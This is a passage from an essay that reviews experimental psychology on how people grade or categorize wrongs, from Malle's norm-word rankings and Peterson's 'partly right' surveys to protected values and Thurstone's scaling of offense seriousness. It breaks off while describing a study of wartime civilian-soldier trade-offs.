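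These findings rest on example sentences that the two authors judged mostly by their own intuition, and they call the results preliminary. They also did not run the tests on "wrong" or "forbidden". Finding out whether a wider public hears differences of degree in words like these requires asking people directly.

### Ranking the words for a prohibition

In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), the psychologist Bertram Malle reports four studies of the words people use to state norms. Psychologists had long asked people to rate how bad or blameworthy acts are, but those ratings also depend on the outcome and on the person's intentions and character. To isolate the norm itself, Malle looked at how people teach norms to others. Someone explaining local customs to a visitor might say that an act is discouraged, unacceptable or forbidden. If these words express different strengths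 of the same kind of norm, people should agree on how to order them.

In the first study, he recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had usable data from 94. Each person dragged 23 words into order, either from very strongly prohibited to not prohibited or from very strongly prescribed to not prescribed. A few words for permission, such as "optional" or "perfectly okay", marked the bottom of each list.

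Malle measured agreement by correlating each person's ranking with that of the whole group, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.76 for prohibitions and 0.60 for prescriptions. A stricter measure, how well one person's answers predicted those of another person picked at random, gave 0.59 for prohibitions and 0.37 for prescriptions. When people in other studies rated how bad various acts were, the two measures were 0.72 and 0.51. So people agreed about the strength of prohibition words at least as much as about the badness of acts.

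Nine people's rankings ran against the group's. Five of them ranked prohibitions, and excluding those five raises agreement on prohibitions to 0.88. Some of them may have ranked the words in reverse by mistake, but excluding people because they disagree is bound to raise agreement. Malle reports that his later results were much the same whether or not he excluded them.

In the second study, 393 people rated shorter lists of words from 1 to 10 instead of ranking them. For the words that appeared in both studies, the average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks, for prohibitions and prescriptions alike. The two methods therefore put the words in nearly the same order for the group, though individuals may have been less consistent. Malle also put some words in two different lists to check whether the surrounding words mattered. Their average ratings differed by only 0.09 points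 between lists.

In the third study, 202 people imagined joining a new community and learning its norms. Agreement was somewhat lower, at 0.68 for prohibitions and 0.57 for prescriptions. Participants also placed permission words on a scale from −1 (slightly discouraged) to +1 (slightly encouraged). "Permitted" averaged 0.41, "discretionary" almost exactly zero and "tolerated" −0.25, so even some permission words seem to lean toward encouragement or discouragement.

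For the fourth study, Malle had 190 people rank eight words and rate them from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"), then kept the words that were clearly distinct by both methods.

| Prohibition | Average | Prescription | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frowned upon | 4.25 | Suggested | 5.36 |
| Objectionable | 5.89 | Encouraged | 6.31 |
| Unacceptable | 7.31 | Called for | 7.31 |
| Barred | 9.47 | Expected | 8.87 |
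| Forbidden | 10.58 | Required | 10.30 |

Malle anticipates the objection that people will put words in order if you tell them to. He replies that if the words were synonyms, people would have no reason to agree on the order. This is a good reply, but it only shows that the words differ in strength. People would also agree on the order of drizzle, shower and downpour, and still treat "Is it raining?" as a yes-or-no question. The instructions in the first study also told people that most actions lie somewhere between not prohibited and very strongly prohibited. A participant who thought that every act was either prohibited or not had no way to record that view.

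The words may also differ in more than strength. People can usually do what others frown upon without breaking any rule, so "frowned upon" may describe acts that are bad but permitted. If so, the line between permitted and forbidden falls somewhere in the left half of the table. "Forbidden" is close to the top of the scale, more than three points above "unacceptable". Philosophers use "forbidden" for everything that is not permitted, which would include unacceptable acts, but Malle's participants seem to have understood it to mean only the strongest prohibitions.

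Nobody in these studies judged an act. Malle thinks the grades exist in people's minds and not only in their vocabulary, because different sets of words produced the same four or five levels. But he leaves open whether an "unacceptable" harm is always worse than an "objectionable" one, whatever the act. He also doesn't know whether equal gaps on the scale represent equal differences in people's minds. "Encouraged" is about one point above "suggested", and "called for" one point above "encouraged", but the two steps may not be the same size.

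An earlier experiment asked people to judge acts rather than compare words. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) gave online participants 15 short stories and asked each person to judge them using only one of four words ("wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy"). People called acts wrong or inappropriate more readily than forbidden or blameworthy. This fits Malle's third study, in which "inappropriate" was much weaker than "forbidden". But the effects were small, and the researchers concluded that studies using different words can legitimately be compared. People may distinguish these words more finely when they see them side by side than when they apply one of them to an act.

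### "A bit right and a bit wrong"

Malle's results are equally consistent with a scale that has a dividing line and a scale that has none. Peterson asked whether people think one act can be somewhat right and somewhat wrong. Phrases like "somewhat right" are too rare for linguists to study in large collections of text, so he ran three surveys. The first two went to students in engineering ethics classes at Texas A&M University, 715 in 2019 and 578 in 2020. The third went to 182 Americans who had voted in the 2016 election.

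In one part of the surveys, respondents rated their agreement with general statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statement about ethics was that rightness and wrongness come in degrees, that the boundary between right and wrong acts is not always sharp, and that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. Peterson wrote parallel statements about other subjects, such as colors and mathematical truth.

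| Comes in degrees | 2019 students | 2020 students | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Right and wrong | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Scientific evidence | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Scientific facts | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Mathematical truth | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Among the students, the difference between colors and morality was not statistically significant, but the voters agreed more strongly about colors. Peterson also checked whether people were only reporting how much disagreement there is about morality. They saw more disagreement about morality than about mathematics, but they still thought rightness comes in degrees even where nobody disagrees.

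These figures are hard to interpret because each statement makes three claims at once. Someone who thinks only that the boundary between right and wrong is blurred, as with noise at a midnight party, might agree with the whole statement, so agreement is poor evidence for a middle zone.

Peterson then asked about lying when a lie would bring about the best consequences. The most popular answer in all three surveys was that this is sometimes right to some degree but also wrong to some degree. In the first survey, which had four answers, 88.2 percent of respondents chose it, compared with 75.0 percent in the second, which had five, and 58.9 percent in the third, which had six. Peterson attributes the decline to the growing number of options. If so, the exact percentages depend heavily on which other answers are offered.

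The results for speeding in an emergency were similar, though 23.3 percent of the voters said it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong but never a bit of both, and another 15.6 percent said it is always right. Peterson suggests that the voters were less troubled by speeding because they were older than the students and more used to driving.

He also described particular acts. The table shows how many people in the first survey chose "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree".

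| Act | Partly right and partly wrong |
|---|---|
| John lies about his qualifications and gets a job he cannot do | 6.0% |
| Miriam speeds to the airport so as not to miss her flight | 43.0% |
| Josh tells a colleague that he likes her webpage, though he doesn't | 62.9% |
| Adam speeds to take his wife, who is in severe pain but not in danger, to the hospital | 69.3% |
| An airline captain lies to passengers about an engine failure to prevent panic | 71.5% |
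| Jared spends his evening helping a colleague with a new task | 2.5% |

For John's lie, 91.3 percent chose plain "wrong", and 74.9 percent said Jared acted rightly. Peterson points out that this is compatible with gradualism, which claims only that *some* acts are partly right and partly wrong. But the results show that people readily use the plain categories when the reasons nearly all point one way. The gradual answer was popular only when someone broke a rule for a fairly good reason.

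Peterson also reports that only 4 percent of the 715 students persistently used "right" and "wrong" as words without degrees. That figure may be too low, because each student answered up to twelve questions, many of which offered a gradual answer, and choosing a gradual answer even once seems to have excluded a student from the 4 percent.

### Placing acts on a map

If a questionnaire offers phrases such as "to some degree", people may choose them more often than they would have used them on their own. Peterson therefore also asked the students how similar two acts were morally, without using such phrases. The acts were the six above and a seventh, in which Zofia does unpaid work for Engineers Without Borders after graduating. Each student judged four of the 21 possible pairs, and there were 2,830 answers in all. The instructions said that two acts are very similar if both are right or both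 are wrong, and not very similar if one is right and the other wrong.

Peterson analyzed the answers with *multidimensional scaling*, which turns a table of distances into a map. Given the distance between every pair of cities in a country, for example, the method places the cities so that the distances on the map match the table as closely as possible. Peterson's map shows acts instead of cities, with acts that people judged dissimilar far apart. Peterson reasoned that if people sorted acts into two categories, the map would have two clusters on a single line. Instead, John's fraud was at one end, Jared's and Zofia's good deeds were at the other, and the four mixed cases lay in between. The two cases of speeding were also some way from the two well-meant lies along a second dimension, perhaps because people saw the reasons behind them as different. The two-dimensional map fitted the data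 imperfectly, but a three-dimensional version and one that used only the order of the distances produced the same pattern.

This evidence is weaker if the students disagreed about which category each act belonged in, as they may have. Suppose that half of them thought Adam's speeding was simply right and the other half thought it was simply wrong. On a dissimilarity scale from 0 to 6, half would rate the difference between Adam's act and John's fraud as 0 and half as 6, for an average of 3. The average difference from Jared's good deed would also be 3. The map would then place Adam's act halfway between the other two, though no student thought it was in between. Because each student judged only four pairs, the map combines many people's answers and cannot rule this out.

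Peterson also raises the possibility that right and wrong work like hot and cold, where some cold things are colder than others but none of them is a bit hot. He concedes that the similarity judgments fit this idea as well as they fit gradualism, and he relies on the popularity of the gradual answer to decide between them. The argument from the map therefore depends on those answers, though it was supposed to avoid depending on their wording.

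### Right in one respect, wrong in another

In the third survey, people gave the gradual answer less often when nobody suggested it. Peterson described Anouska, who pressures her 80-year-old father into a COVID vaccination and misleads him about the benefits and side effects, and asked for a moral conclusion "all things considered". Of the 95 people who chose from a list, 46.5 percent said that she acted rightly to some degree but also wrongly to some degree. Of the 87 who answered in their own words, only 16.1 percent gave a similar answer, such as "It's a little right and a little wrong."

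The written answers were also harder to classify, and Peterson could not extract a clear overall verdict from 29 percent of them. But even among the people with a clear verdict, only about 23 percent gave gradual answers, compared with about 48 percent of those who chose from the list. He suggests that the list may have helped people express a view they already held but could not put into words. The list may also have given them a view they didn't have, or led them to choose a convenient option that didn't match their own view.

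That different view might be that Anouska did right by her father's health and wrong by deceiving him. Someone who thinks this can still believe that what she did was right on the whole. But if they want to mention both sides, the natural choice from a list of answers is "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree". Faroldi and Soria Ruiz found the same ambiguity in "slightly unethical".

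Peterson rejects this reading. He argues that if people had been thinking of separate parts or aspects of an act, the question about lying would have been unclear to them, and more than about 5 percent would have answered "I don't know" or said that it was impossible to assess. But people who see something right and something wrong in a lie know what they think, and they can express it by choosing the gradual answer. He also cites people's agreement that rightness comes in degrees about as much as colors do, but the statements they agreed with combined several claims.

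The strongest evidence for the rival reading comes from another of Peterson's own experiments. In the third survey, he gave one group the original answers and another group a new set. The new answers began with the statement that there were reasons both for and against what the person did, followed by a verdict that the act was "on balance" right, wrong, or a bit of both.

| Act | Gradual answer, original wording | Gradual answer, new wording |
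|---|---|---|
| Adam speeds to the hospital | 49.5% | 12.6% |
| The captain lies to passengers | 55.8% | 19.5% |
| John lies to get a job | 10.5% | 27.6% |

For Adam and the captain, most of the gradual answers disappeared once people could acknowledge reasons on both sides and still give a plain verdict, as one would expect if many people had chosen the gradual answer only to acknowledge those reasons. The opposite happened for John, and Peterson says there is no obvious explanation for the difference. Perhaps being told there were reasons for John's lie led some people to look for them.

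The groups were small, with 95 people for the original wording and 87 for the new one. A better test would ask people separately what was right about an act, what was wrong about it, and whether the person should have done it. If some still answered "partly" to the last question, their answers would be much harder to explain on the binary view.

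## When do people rule an act out without weighing it?

Weighing an act means comparing the reasons for and against it. Many of Peterson's respondents seemed to do this when they judged the captain who lied to prevent a panic. But people also dismiss some acts without any apparent comparison. Someone whose car breaks down on the way to the airport may think of calling a friend or a taxi, but she will rarely think of hijacking the next car that drives by. Psychologists have studied whether people really rule out such acts without weighing them, and whether they still do so when they have time to think or a strong reason to reconsider.

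### Treating immoral acts as impossible

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, proposed that people start from a small set of options they treat as real possibilities, which usually leaves out immoral acts. Their participants read short stories about people with a problem, such as the stranded traveler, and judged whether each of 144 solutions was possible. Some solutions were ordinary (taking a taxi), and others were physically impossible (levitating to the airport), immoral (hijacking a car) or irrational (selling the car in exchange for a ride). Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds for each answer, and the rest had no time limit.

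Phillips reports in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (TheScienceBreaker) that people in a hurry called immoral or irrational solutions impossible almost 40 percent of the time, while people who took their time rarely did. Ordinary solutions seemed possible to both groups. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, which is a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect any data.

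People use the word "impossible" practically, Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017), to set aside whatever isn't worth their time. This makes it easier to understand why people would call hijacking a car impossible, but it weakens the case for a distinct moral category. Hurried participants treated selling the car for a ride, which is foolish but not forbidden, much as they treated hijacking one. They still called the immoral solutions possible more than half of the time. And Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, concluded from research across the cognitive sciences that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. Value comes in degrees, so hijacking may be missing from the traveler's options because such acts usually turn out badly, and not because she has applied a rule against it.

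The effect, whatever its cause, also occurs with words other than "possible". The researchers' account on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2017) describes a similar pattern in judgments of what a person "could", "might" or "may" do. The effect also occurs in judgments about whether someone was forced to act. People seem to base these judgments on their first sense of the options, even when they have time to reflect. The traveler might say that she was forced to miss her flight, and few listeners would object that she could have hijacked a car.

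### One quick "no"

In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, Acierno, Mischel and Phillips asked whether quick moral judgments depend on what seems possible. They wrote 12 stories with 20 actions each. In one, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class, where one child is allergic to nuts, and just before serving it, she discovers that it contains nuts. She could serve ice cream instead (an ordinary action), find a nut-free cake in the house (improbable), postpone the party for a month (irrational), lie that the cake is nut-free (immoral) or zap the nuts out of it (impossible).

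The researchers asked each of 584 people one of five yes-or-no questions about the actions: whether an action was morally acceptable, whether it was okay, whether people should allow it, whether the participant would approve of it, or whether the person should do it. Hurried participants had 1.55 seconds per action. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of people who said yes to each action, then correlated the shares for each pair of questions. The table shows the average correlations.

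| Actions | Answered quickly | Answered slowly |
|---|---|---|
| All 240 | 0.970 | 0.885 |
| Immoral actions only | 0.829 | 0.226 |

The five questions differ in meaning. Several actions may be acceptable for Emily even if there is only one she should take. People with time to think answered differently depending on the question, and their answers diverged most between questions with clearly different meanings, such as "acceptable" and "should". People in a hurry gave much the same answer whichever question they got. Acierno and colleagues conclude that moral judgments start from a common response and separate only on reflection.

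Time pressure had no significant effect on how often people condemned the immoral actions, but it made them more likely to reject improbable, irrational and impossible ones. This does not fit a general tendency to say no, which would have raised rejections of every kind of action. Random answering does not fit either, because it would have lowered the correlations, and they rose. Discovering a nut-free cake in the house is not wrong, so the quick "no" seems to cover more than "forbidden" and may mean something closer to "not an option".

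To test this, the researchers had another 192 people judge whether the same actions were possible. Across the five questions, quick moral judgments correlated with quick judgments of possibility at 0.68 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for slow moral judgments. The researchers also checked each question within each of the five kinds of action. Quick moral judgments correlated significantly with quick judgments of possibility in 21 of these 25 combinations, and slow ones did in 11.

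The researchers start from the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* reports experiments in which ordinary people rejected this principle. Participants thought someone could have a moral duty she was unable to fulfill, though they were much less willing to blame her for failing. If this finding is right, the correlations probably don't come from people reasoning that an impossible act cannot be a duty. They could still arise because one quick impression influences both judgments.

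It is harder to say whether the quick response is categorical. Everyone had to answer yes or no, so a participant who found one lie slightly worse than another could not show it. If hurried participants had rejected all 48 immoral actions, there would have been no variation to correlate, so the correlation of 0.829 means that some immoral actions regularly got more yes answers than others, whichever question people were asked. Those actions may have been less bad, or it may have been less clear that they were wrong at all.

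People can also adopt a categorical attitude to an act and then drop it. In three experiments, *The Importance of Moral Construal* found that people evaluated the same actions faster and more extremely when they judged them in moral rather than non-moral terms, and that they could switch between the two very quickly. Extreme evaluations are not necessarily categorical, however, since a person can put two acts near the bottom of a scale and still rank one below the other.

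### Breaking a rule and doing wrong

Philosophers have long discussed two cases in which one death would prevent five. In the *trolley* case, someone can flip a switch to divert a runaway train car from five workers onto a track where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the car's path. Most people accept flipping the switch but condemn the push. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues attributed the difference to the stronger emotional response people have to pushing someone to his death, which is a more personal kind of harm.

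Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, replied that this account neglects the role of rules. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) reports that one of their examples was circumcision. It is as personal as pushing someone, but people don't usually think parents who choose it for a son are doing wrong, because their culture has no rule against it. In two experiments, Nichols and Mallon removed most of the emotional force from the trolley and footbridge cases, and people still judged the two differently.

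In a third experiment, participants judged separately whether an act broke a moral rule and whether it was wrong, all things considered. In the most extreme version that Bartels describes, a virus will kill billions of people unless someone pushes the man. Of the participants, 68 percent said that pushing him would violate a moral rule, but only 24 percent said that it would be wrong. So at least 44 percent thought that it broke a rule but was not wrong.

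These people seem to have made two kinds of judgment. The first is categorical, because pushing the man breaks the same rule whether it saves five people or billions. The second takes the stakes into account and can reach the opposite conclusion. Ross's theory allows for both, since a duty can count against an act without settling whether the act is wrong. Someone who thought that breaking a rule settled the matter would have given the same answer to both questions.

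The experiment doesn't show how people get from the rule to the verdict. They may weigh the man's life against the lives he could save. Or they may think the rule has an exception for disasters, as perhaps some of the 32 percent who saw no broken rule did. The legal philosopher Charles Fried, whom Bartels quotes, held that catastrophes are a distinct category in which the usual moral categories no longer apply, but he denied that this makes right and wrong a matter of degree. Levine and colleagues (2024) propose that people decide whether they may break a rule by imagining what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate, which could let them set the rule aside without counting lives.

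Emotion also affects how readily people make exceptions to a rule. Nichols found that people consider spitting at the table less permissible than playing with one's food, especially if they are easily disgusted. He and Mallon then found that people are more likely to call an act wrong, all things considered, when it breaks a rule with strong feelings behind it. Bartels tested this with 71 students and 14 dilemmas. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers, and a baby's crying will give them away unless someone smothers it. On a scale from 0 (refusing to do harm) to 1 (willing to do it), the average answer was 0.45. When Bartels added a vivid description of the act, such as the baby struggling for breath, the average fell to 0.37, though the description changed neither the rule nor the number of deaths. Students who agreed more strongly with statements such as "One should never psychologically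 or physically harm another person" were also less willing to do harm, so emotion does not fully explain the refusals.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say that no benefit could justify certain acts. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, called a value protected if a person resists trading it for other values, particularly economic ones. Researchers test for protected values by asking about acts such as causing the extinction of fish species. Participants can say that they don't object, that the act is acceptable for great enough benefits, or that it is "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits". Those who give the last answer have a protected value.

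Baron and Spranca's theory is that people who rule an act out without weighing it are following an absolute rule about actions, rather than just putting a very high value on an outcome. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) illustrates the difference with a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 species downstream. Someone who cared only about how many species survive would open the dam. Yet people with a protected value for species were less willing to open it than others, and some would not cause a single extinction to prevent 20. They seem to object to the act of destroying a species more than to its loss.

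Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, describe other signs of a rule. People with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, much as the Stoics thought the pilot equally at fault whether he lost gold or straw. They also say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if buying them wouldn't affect any forest. Lim and Baron found the same properties in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and concluded that neither posturing nor strength of feeling alone explained them.

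The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied what they call *sacred values*, which a moral community treats as infinitely important and so beyond comparison with ordinary goods. Exchanging such a value for money, as in auctioning body parts, is a *taboo trade-off*. According to Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, people responded to such proposals with outrage and "moral cleansing", or efforts to reaffirm their own moral standing. Bartels adds that even reasoning about the costs and benefits of such goods can provoke outrage. Outrage at the weighing itself is better evidence than refusal alone of a categorical attitude that the good should have no price, since a person may refuse a trade after weighing it and finding the price too low.

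### What happens under pressure

Baron and Leshner suspected that many protected values are hasty generalizations. People may agree that all apples are red until they think of a green one, and say that nothing could justify destroying a rainforest until they think of a cure for cancer. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 13 acts to 50 students, who said in 57 percent of cases that no benefit could make the act acceptable. The figure was 90 percent for a company dumping trash in a river and 28 percent for eating tuna when the fishing kills dolphins. The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would justify the acts they had ruled out. They managed this for about half of their protected values but changed their answers for only 10 percent.

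In a later experiment with 63 people, some participants had to think of benefits for only half of the acts, as a comparison. The share of protected answers fell from 48 to 34 percent for those acts and hardly changed for the others (46 to 47 percent). So trying to find a counterexample weakens such claims, but only for the acts people have thought about.

Across the whole experiment, people had to look for benefits that would justify violating 51 of their protected values, and they gave up 17 of those values and kept 34. In 18 of the 34 cases they could think of no sufficient benefit. In the other 16 they thought of one but still said that the act was unacceptable however great the benefits. In 11 of those 16 cases the benefit was of the same kind as the loss, such as saving some species by sacrificing others. These people may have a rule against exchanging species for anything else but not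 object to losing a few species to save more.

In another experiment by Baron and Leshner, people could qualify their answers. They still said in 38 percent of cases that they could not imagine any situation in which the act would be acceptable. In 28 percent, they said it was unacceptable as a general rule but that there should be exceptions if we are sure enough. This second answer resembles that of Nichols and Mallon's participants, who kept the rule but allowed someone to break it. In a further experiment, people faced conflicts between two protected values, such as saving endangered species and enforcing laws against sweatshops. They thought it immoral to sacrifice either one in only about a third of cases. People were also less likely to claim a protected value when the harm was small or unlikely.

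These results show that many people overstate how absolute their values are, but not that everyone does. People who cannot think of a great enough benefit may have a rule without exceptions, or they may not have thought of the right case.

### When the task changes

How researchers ask also affects whether people with protected values seem to care about consequences. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 students the dam problem and two others in one of two formats. One group said whether they would open the dam and then gave the largest number of extinctions downstream that they would accept to save the 20 species. In this group, students with protected values accepted fewer extinctions than other students, as Ritov and Baron had found. The other group said whether they would open the dam if doing so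 would kill 2 species, then 6, 10, 14 and 18. In this group, students with protected values accepted more extinctions than the others.

Bartels and Medin explain the reversal by attention. Asking people for a limit draws their attention to whether they may do harm at all, while showing them a list of numbers suggests that some trade is appropriate and draws their attention to the species saved. They compare this to selling a family heirloom. The owner may be reluctant to sell at any price, but once she decides to sell, the same attachment makes her insist on the best price. This explanation is plausible for people who care deeply about something, but a footnote records Baron's objection to the measure. Someone who answered yes to all five questions scored as highly sensitive to numbers, though she may have wanted to act whatever the numbers were.

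Students in Bartels (2008) judged decisions by government officials, such as whether to use a vaccine that would save 600 children from a fatal disease but kill 480 of them itself. Some students saw one decision at a time and rated the harmful action from 1 (strong disapproval) to 8 (strong approval). Their ratings averaged 4.30 when they had a protected value at stake, meaning they had said such harm was unacceptable however great the benefits, and 5.39 when they did not. Protected values therefore lowered approval, but 4.30 is still surprisingly mild, since it is close to the middle of the scale and slightly above the 4.07 that the same students gave to officials who did nothing and let every child die.

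About two months later, 32 of the 48 students returned and judged both decisions side by side. They preferred the harmful action for all seven problems, with or without a protected value. Seeing the options together made it obvious that one led to 480 deaths and the other to 600. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found a similar shift with the trolley and footbridge cases. People who considered both at once tended to reject the distinction between intended and incidental harm that seems to separate the two cases.

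People can prefer an option and still think it breaks a moral rule. Bartels asked whether an official had broken a moral rule only when students saw a single decision, so some of those who later preferred the vaccine may still have thought that using it broke a rule. Protected values can also require action as well as forbid it. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) found that people with strong protected values for the environment more often felt obliged to act than forbidden to. Their choices also stayed the same whether the researchers described the outcomes as gains or as losses, while other people's choices shifted.

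### Moral judgment as sorting

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) make the most general case for categories in *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*. Their theory has three premises. Making a moral judgment means categorizing something as right, wrong or not morally relevant. People do this with the same mental process they use for every other kind of category. They do it while pursuing their goals, so the result depends heavily on context.

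McHugh and colleagues compare this process to forming the category "things to pack into a suitcase". A toothbrush doesn't normally belong to that category, but it does when someone is about to travel, and frequent travelers form the category more easily. Similarly, a child learns on many occasions that hitting is wrong and that kicking is wrong, until the judgment becomes a habit. She may then group the two as "causing harm to people". McHugh and colleagues think the result can look like a moral rule without any rule underlying it, and that no set of conditions defines everything that is wrong.

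The theory predicts *moral dumbfounding*, in which people insist that an act is wrong but cannot give a reason. It typically happens with harmless taboo acts, such as consensual incest. On this account, people consistently treat these acts as wrong but rarely discuss them, so they learn the category without learning any arguments for it and classify the act without weighing anything. But if judgments can vary with any feature of the context, it is hard to say which pattern of judgments would count against the theory. Its explanation of dumbfounding is easier to test, because it implies that people should have more reasons ready for wrongs they often argue about.

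People can sort acts into categories and still grade them, as they do with Hurka's three wrongs. McHugh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that people arrange their categories by severity as those categories become more general. Membership in a category can also be a matter of degree, since some acts are clearer examples of wrongdoing than others. A clear example isn't necessarily a grave one: stealing a bicycle is a textbook case of wrongdoing but not an especially serious one. Sorting is also compatible with an underlying scale, as Sinhababu's hot days illustrate.

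So a person may condemn an act at once, and even be unable to say why, before reaching a final verdict. With a little more time, most people agree that the traveler could hijack a car. Most people who thought pushing the man broke a rule did not think it was wrong when billions of lives depended on it. The experiments establish a categorical first response, and sometimes a categorical rule, which people can keep while reaching a different conclusion about what someone should do.

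## When do people weigh wrongs by degree?

People who immediately condemn both murder and smuggling can still say which is worse. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone thought most people would also say that murder is much worse than smuggling, but that smuggling and bootlegging are close in seriousness. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he tried to measure such differences.

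### Turning votes into distances

Thurstone paired each of 19 offenses, including homicide, forgery, libel and vagrancy, with every other, making 171 pairs. He asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious offense in each pair. Students who thought two offenses equally serious still had to choose, even if they were guessing.

One student's choices only rank the wrongs, so Thurstone used the percentages for the whole group to calculate the distances between them. He reasoned that if 90 percent of students think A is worse than B, but only 55 percent think B is worse than C, then A and B must be further apart than B and C.

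To convert percentages into distances, he assumed that how serious an offense seems varies from one judgment to the next, following a bell curve around a fixed average. If two offenses have averages that are far apart, the variation rarely reverses their order, so nearly everyone underlines the same one. If the averages are close, the vote splits. As a formula:

> share who judge k worse than a = Φ((k − a) / σ)

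Here k and a are the average seriousness of the two offenses, σ is the typical variation in the difference between them, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. A vote of 90 percent corresponds to a gap of 1.28σ and a vote of 55 percent to a gap of 0.13σ, so A and B are about ten times as far apart as B and C.

Thurstone combined all the comparisons involving each offense to place it on a scale, with vagrancy, the least serious, at zero. Seduction came out at 2.27 and forgery at 1.56. From the positions and the variation he estimated for each offense, he calculated that 83 percent of students should have called seduction worse than forgery, and 82 percent did. For some other pairs he was off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and occasionally by 8 or 9. This is fairly good evidence for a single scale, because placing 19 offenses on one line might not have matched 171 percentages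 this closely.

Rape and homicide ranked highest, and all four sex offenses ranked above every property offense. When students compared the top two directly, 56 percent called homicide worse, but comparisons with the other offenses put rape first. Thurstone suspected that this discrepancy was only noise. When researchers repeated the study after the Watergate scandal, the perceived seriousness of sex offenses had kept falling, as it had since at least 1966. The researchers also added seven offenses related to Watergate, which participants ranked below only crimes that directly threatened a person.

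Thurstone's distances between offenses are less reliable than his ranking because he calculated them from how much people disagreed. If everyone agreed that stealing $200 is worse than stealing $190, his formula would put the two infinitely far apart, even though they are almost equally bad. Trynes (1993) had a version of this problem when 78 New Zealand students and army personnel compared ten crimes, from murder to possessing cannabis. So many votes were unanimous or nearly so that she needed a special method for incomplete data. Thurstone admitted that treating one judgment from each of 266 people like 266 judgments from one person was a weak point in his argument.

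Some people also resist ranking crimes by name. *Seriousness of Crimes* describes a survey in which 158 judges received a questionnaire modeled on Thurstone's and only 80 returned it. Thirteen wrote letters of criticism instead, and many felt unable or unwilling to compare crimes without the details of each case. The survey's author replied that a judge reading someone's criminal record seldom has more than the names of the crimes.

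### Do people agree about the order?

The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang wanted to use such judgments to measure crime. If a town has ten burglaries one year and two murders the next, it has fewer crimes, but few residents would say that things have improved. In the 1960s they collected ratings of seriousness from groups meant to represent middle-class American values, so that graver offenses could count for more. Akman and Normandeau (1968), in *Towards the Measurement of Criminality in Canada*, repeated the work and proposed a Canadian index. An index like this depends on the distances between ratings, because it has to set how many burglaries count as much as one murder, and it is fair only if people roughly agree on the number.

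Evidence is better for agreement on how wrongs rank by seriousness. Robinson and Kurzban, in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, report that people's intuitions about physical aggression, theft and fraud are specific and widely shared across demographic groups and cultures. In *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, Robinson explains that people agree on how blameworthy cases are relative to each other, but not on the sentence for each. He thinks the ranking nearly determines the sentences, because there are a limited number of meaningfully different punishments, and ranking enough cases places each one close to a particular punishment.

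That argument works only if people also agree on where the range begins and ends. Two judges could rank ten thefts identically, yet one could give sentences of one to ten months and the other one to ten years. *Disagreements about Justice* (2013) acknowledges that some people prefer harsher punishment across the board, and treats this as hiding their agreement about relative blame. But the difference in sentences could also reflect disagreement about how bad the thefts are. In *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice*, Jones, Robinson and Kurzban (2007) quote a skeptic who grants some agreement about the relative harm of crimes but sees great variation in how much harm people think each involves.

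Critics also doubt how far the agreement on order extends. Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, argue that evaluations of wrongdoing vary significantly between cultural groups. They point out that, by their opponents' own account, the 24 test cases relied only on principles already known to command near unanimity. High agreement on such cases is unsurprising. Jones and Kurzban, in *Intuitions of Punishment*, replied that people still agree remarkably well in ranking physical harms, takings of property and deceptions. This may hold only for clear cases. *Disagreements about Justice* itself reports that agreement breaks down as cases move away from that core.

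### How many civilians for how many soldiers?

Ranking the crimes on Thurstone's list does not require anyone to accept a wrong for the sake of something else. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested whether people would accept one. In their dilemma, country A is certain to win a war against country B, but it can bomb B's civilians to force an earlier surrender, which would save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, six million soldiers will die if A drops no bombs, and none will die if it kills four million civilians. Between these extremes, A saves about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills.

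The trolley and footbridge cases offer only two choices, but in this study people could usually pick a number in between. The researchers asked 1,745 American adults to choose the outcome that *felt* morally right in 21 scenarios. The scenarios differed in how many soldiers were at risk and how many soldiers each civilian's death would save, from 1.17 to 7. In the basic version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. Each person answered all 21 scenarios for this version and again for a version in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

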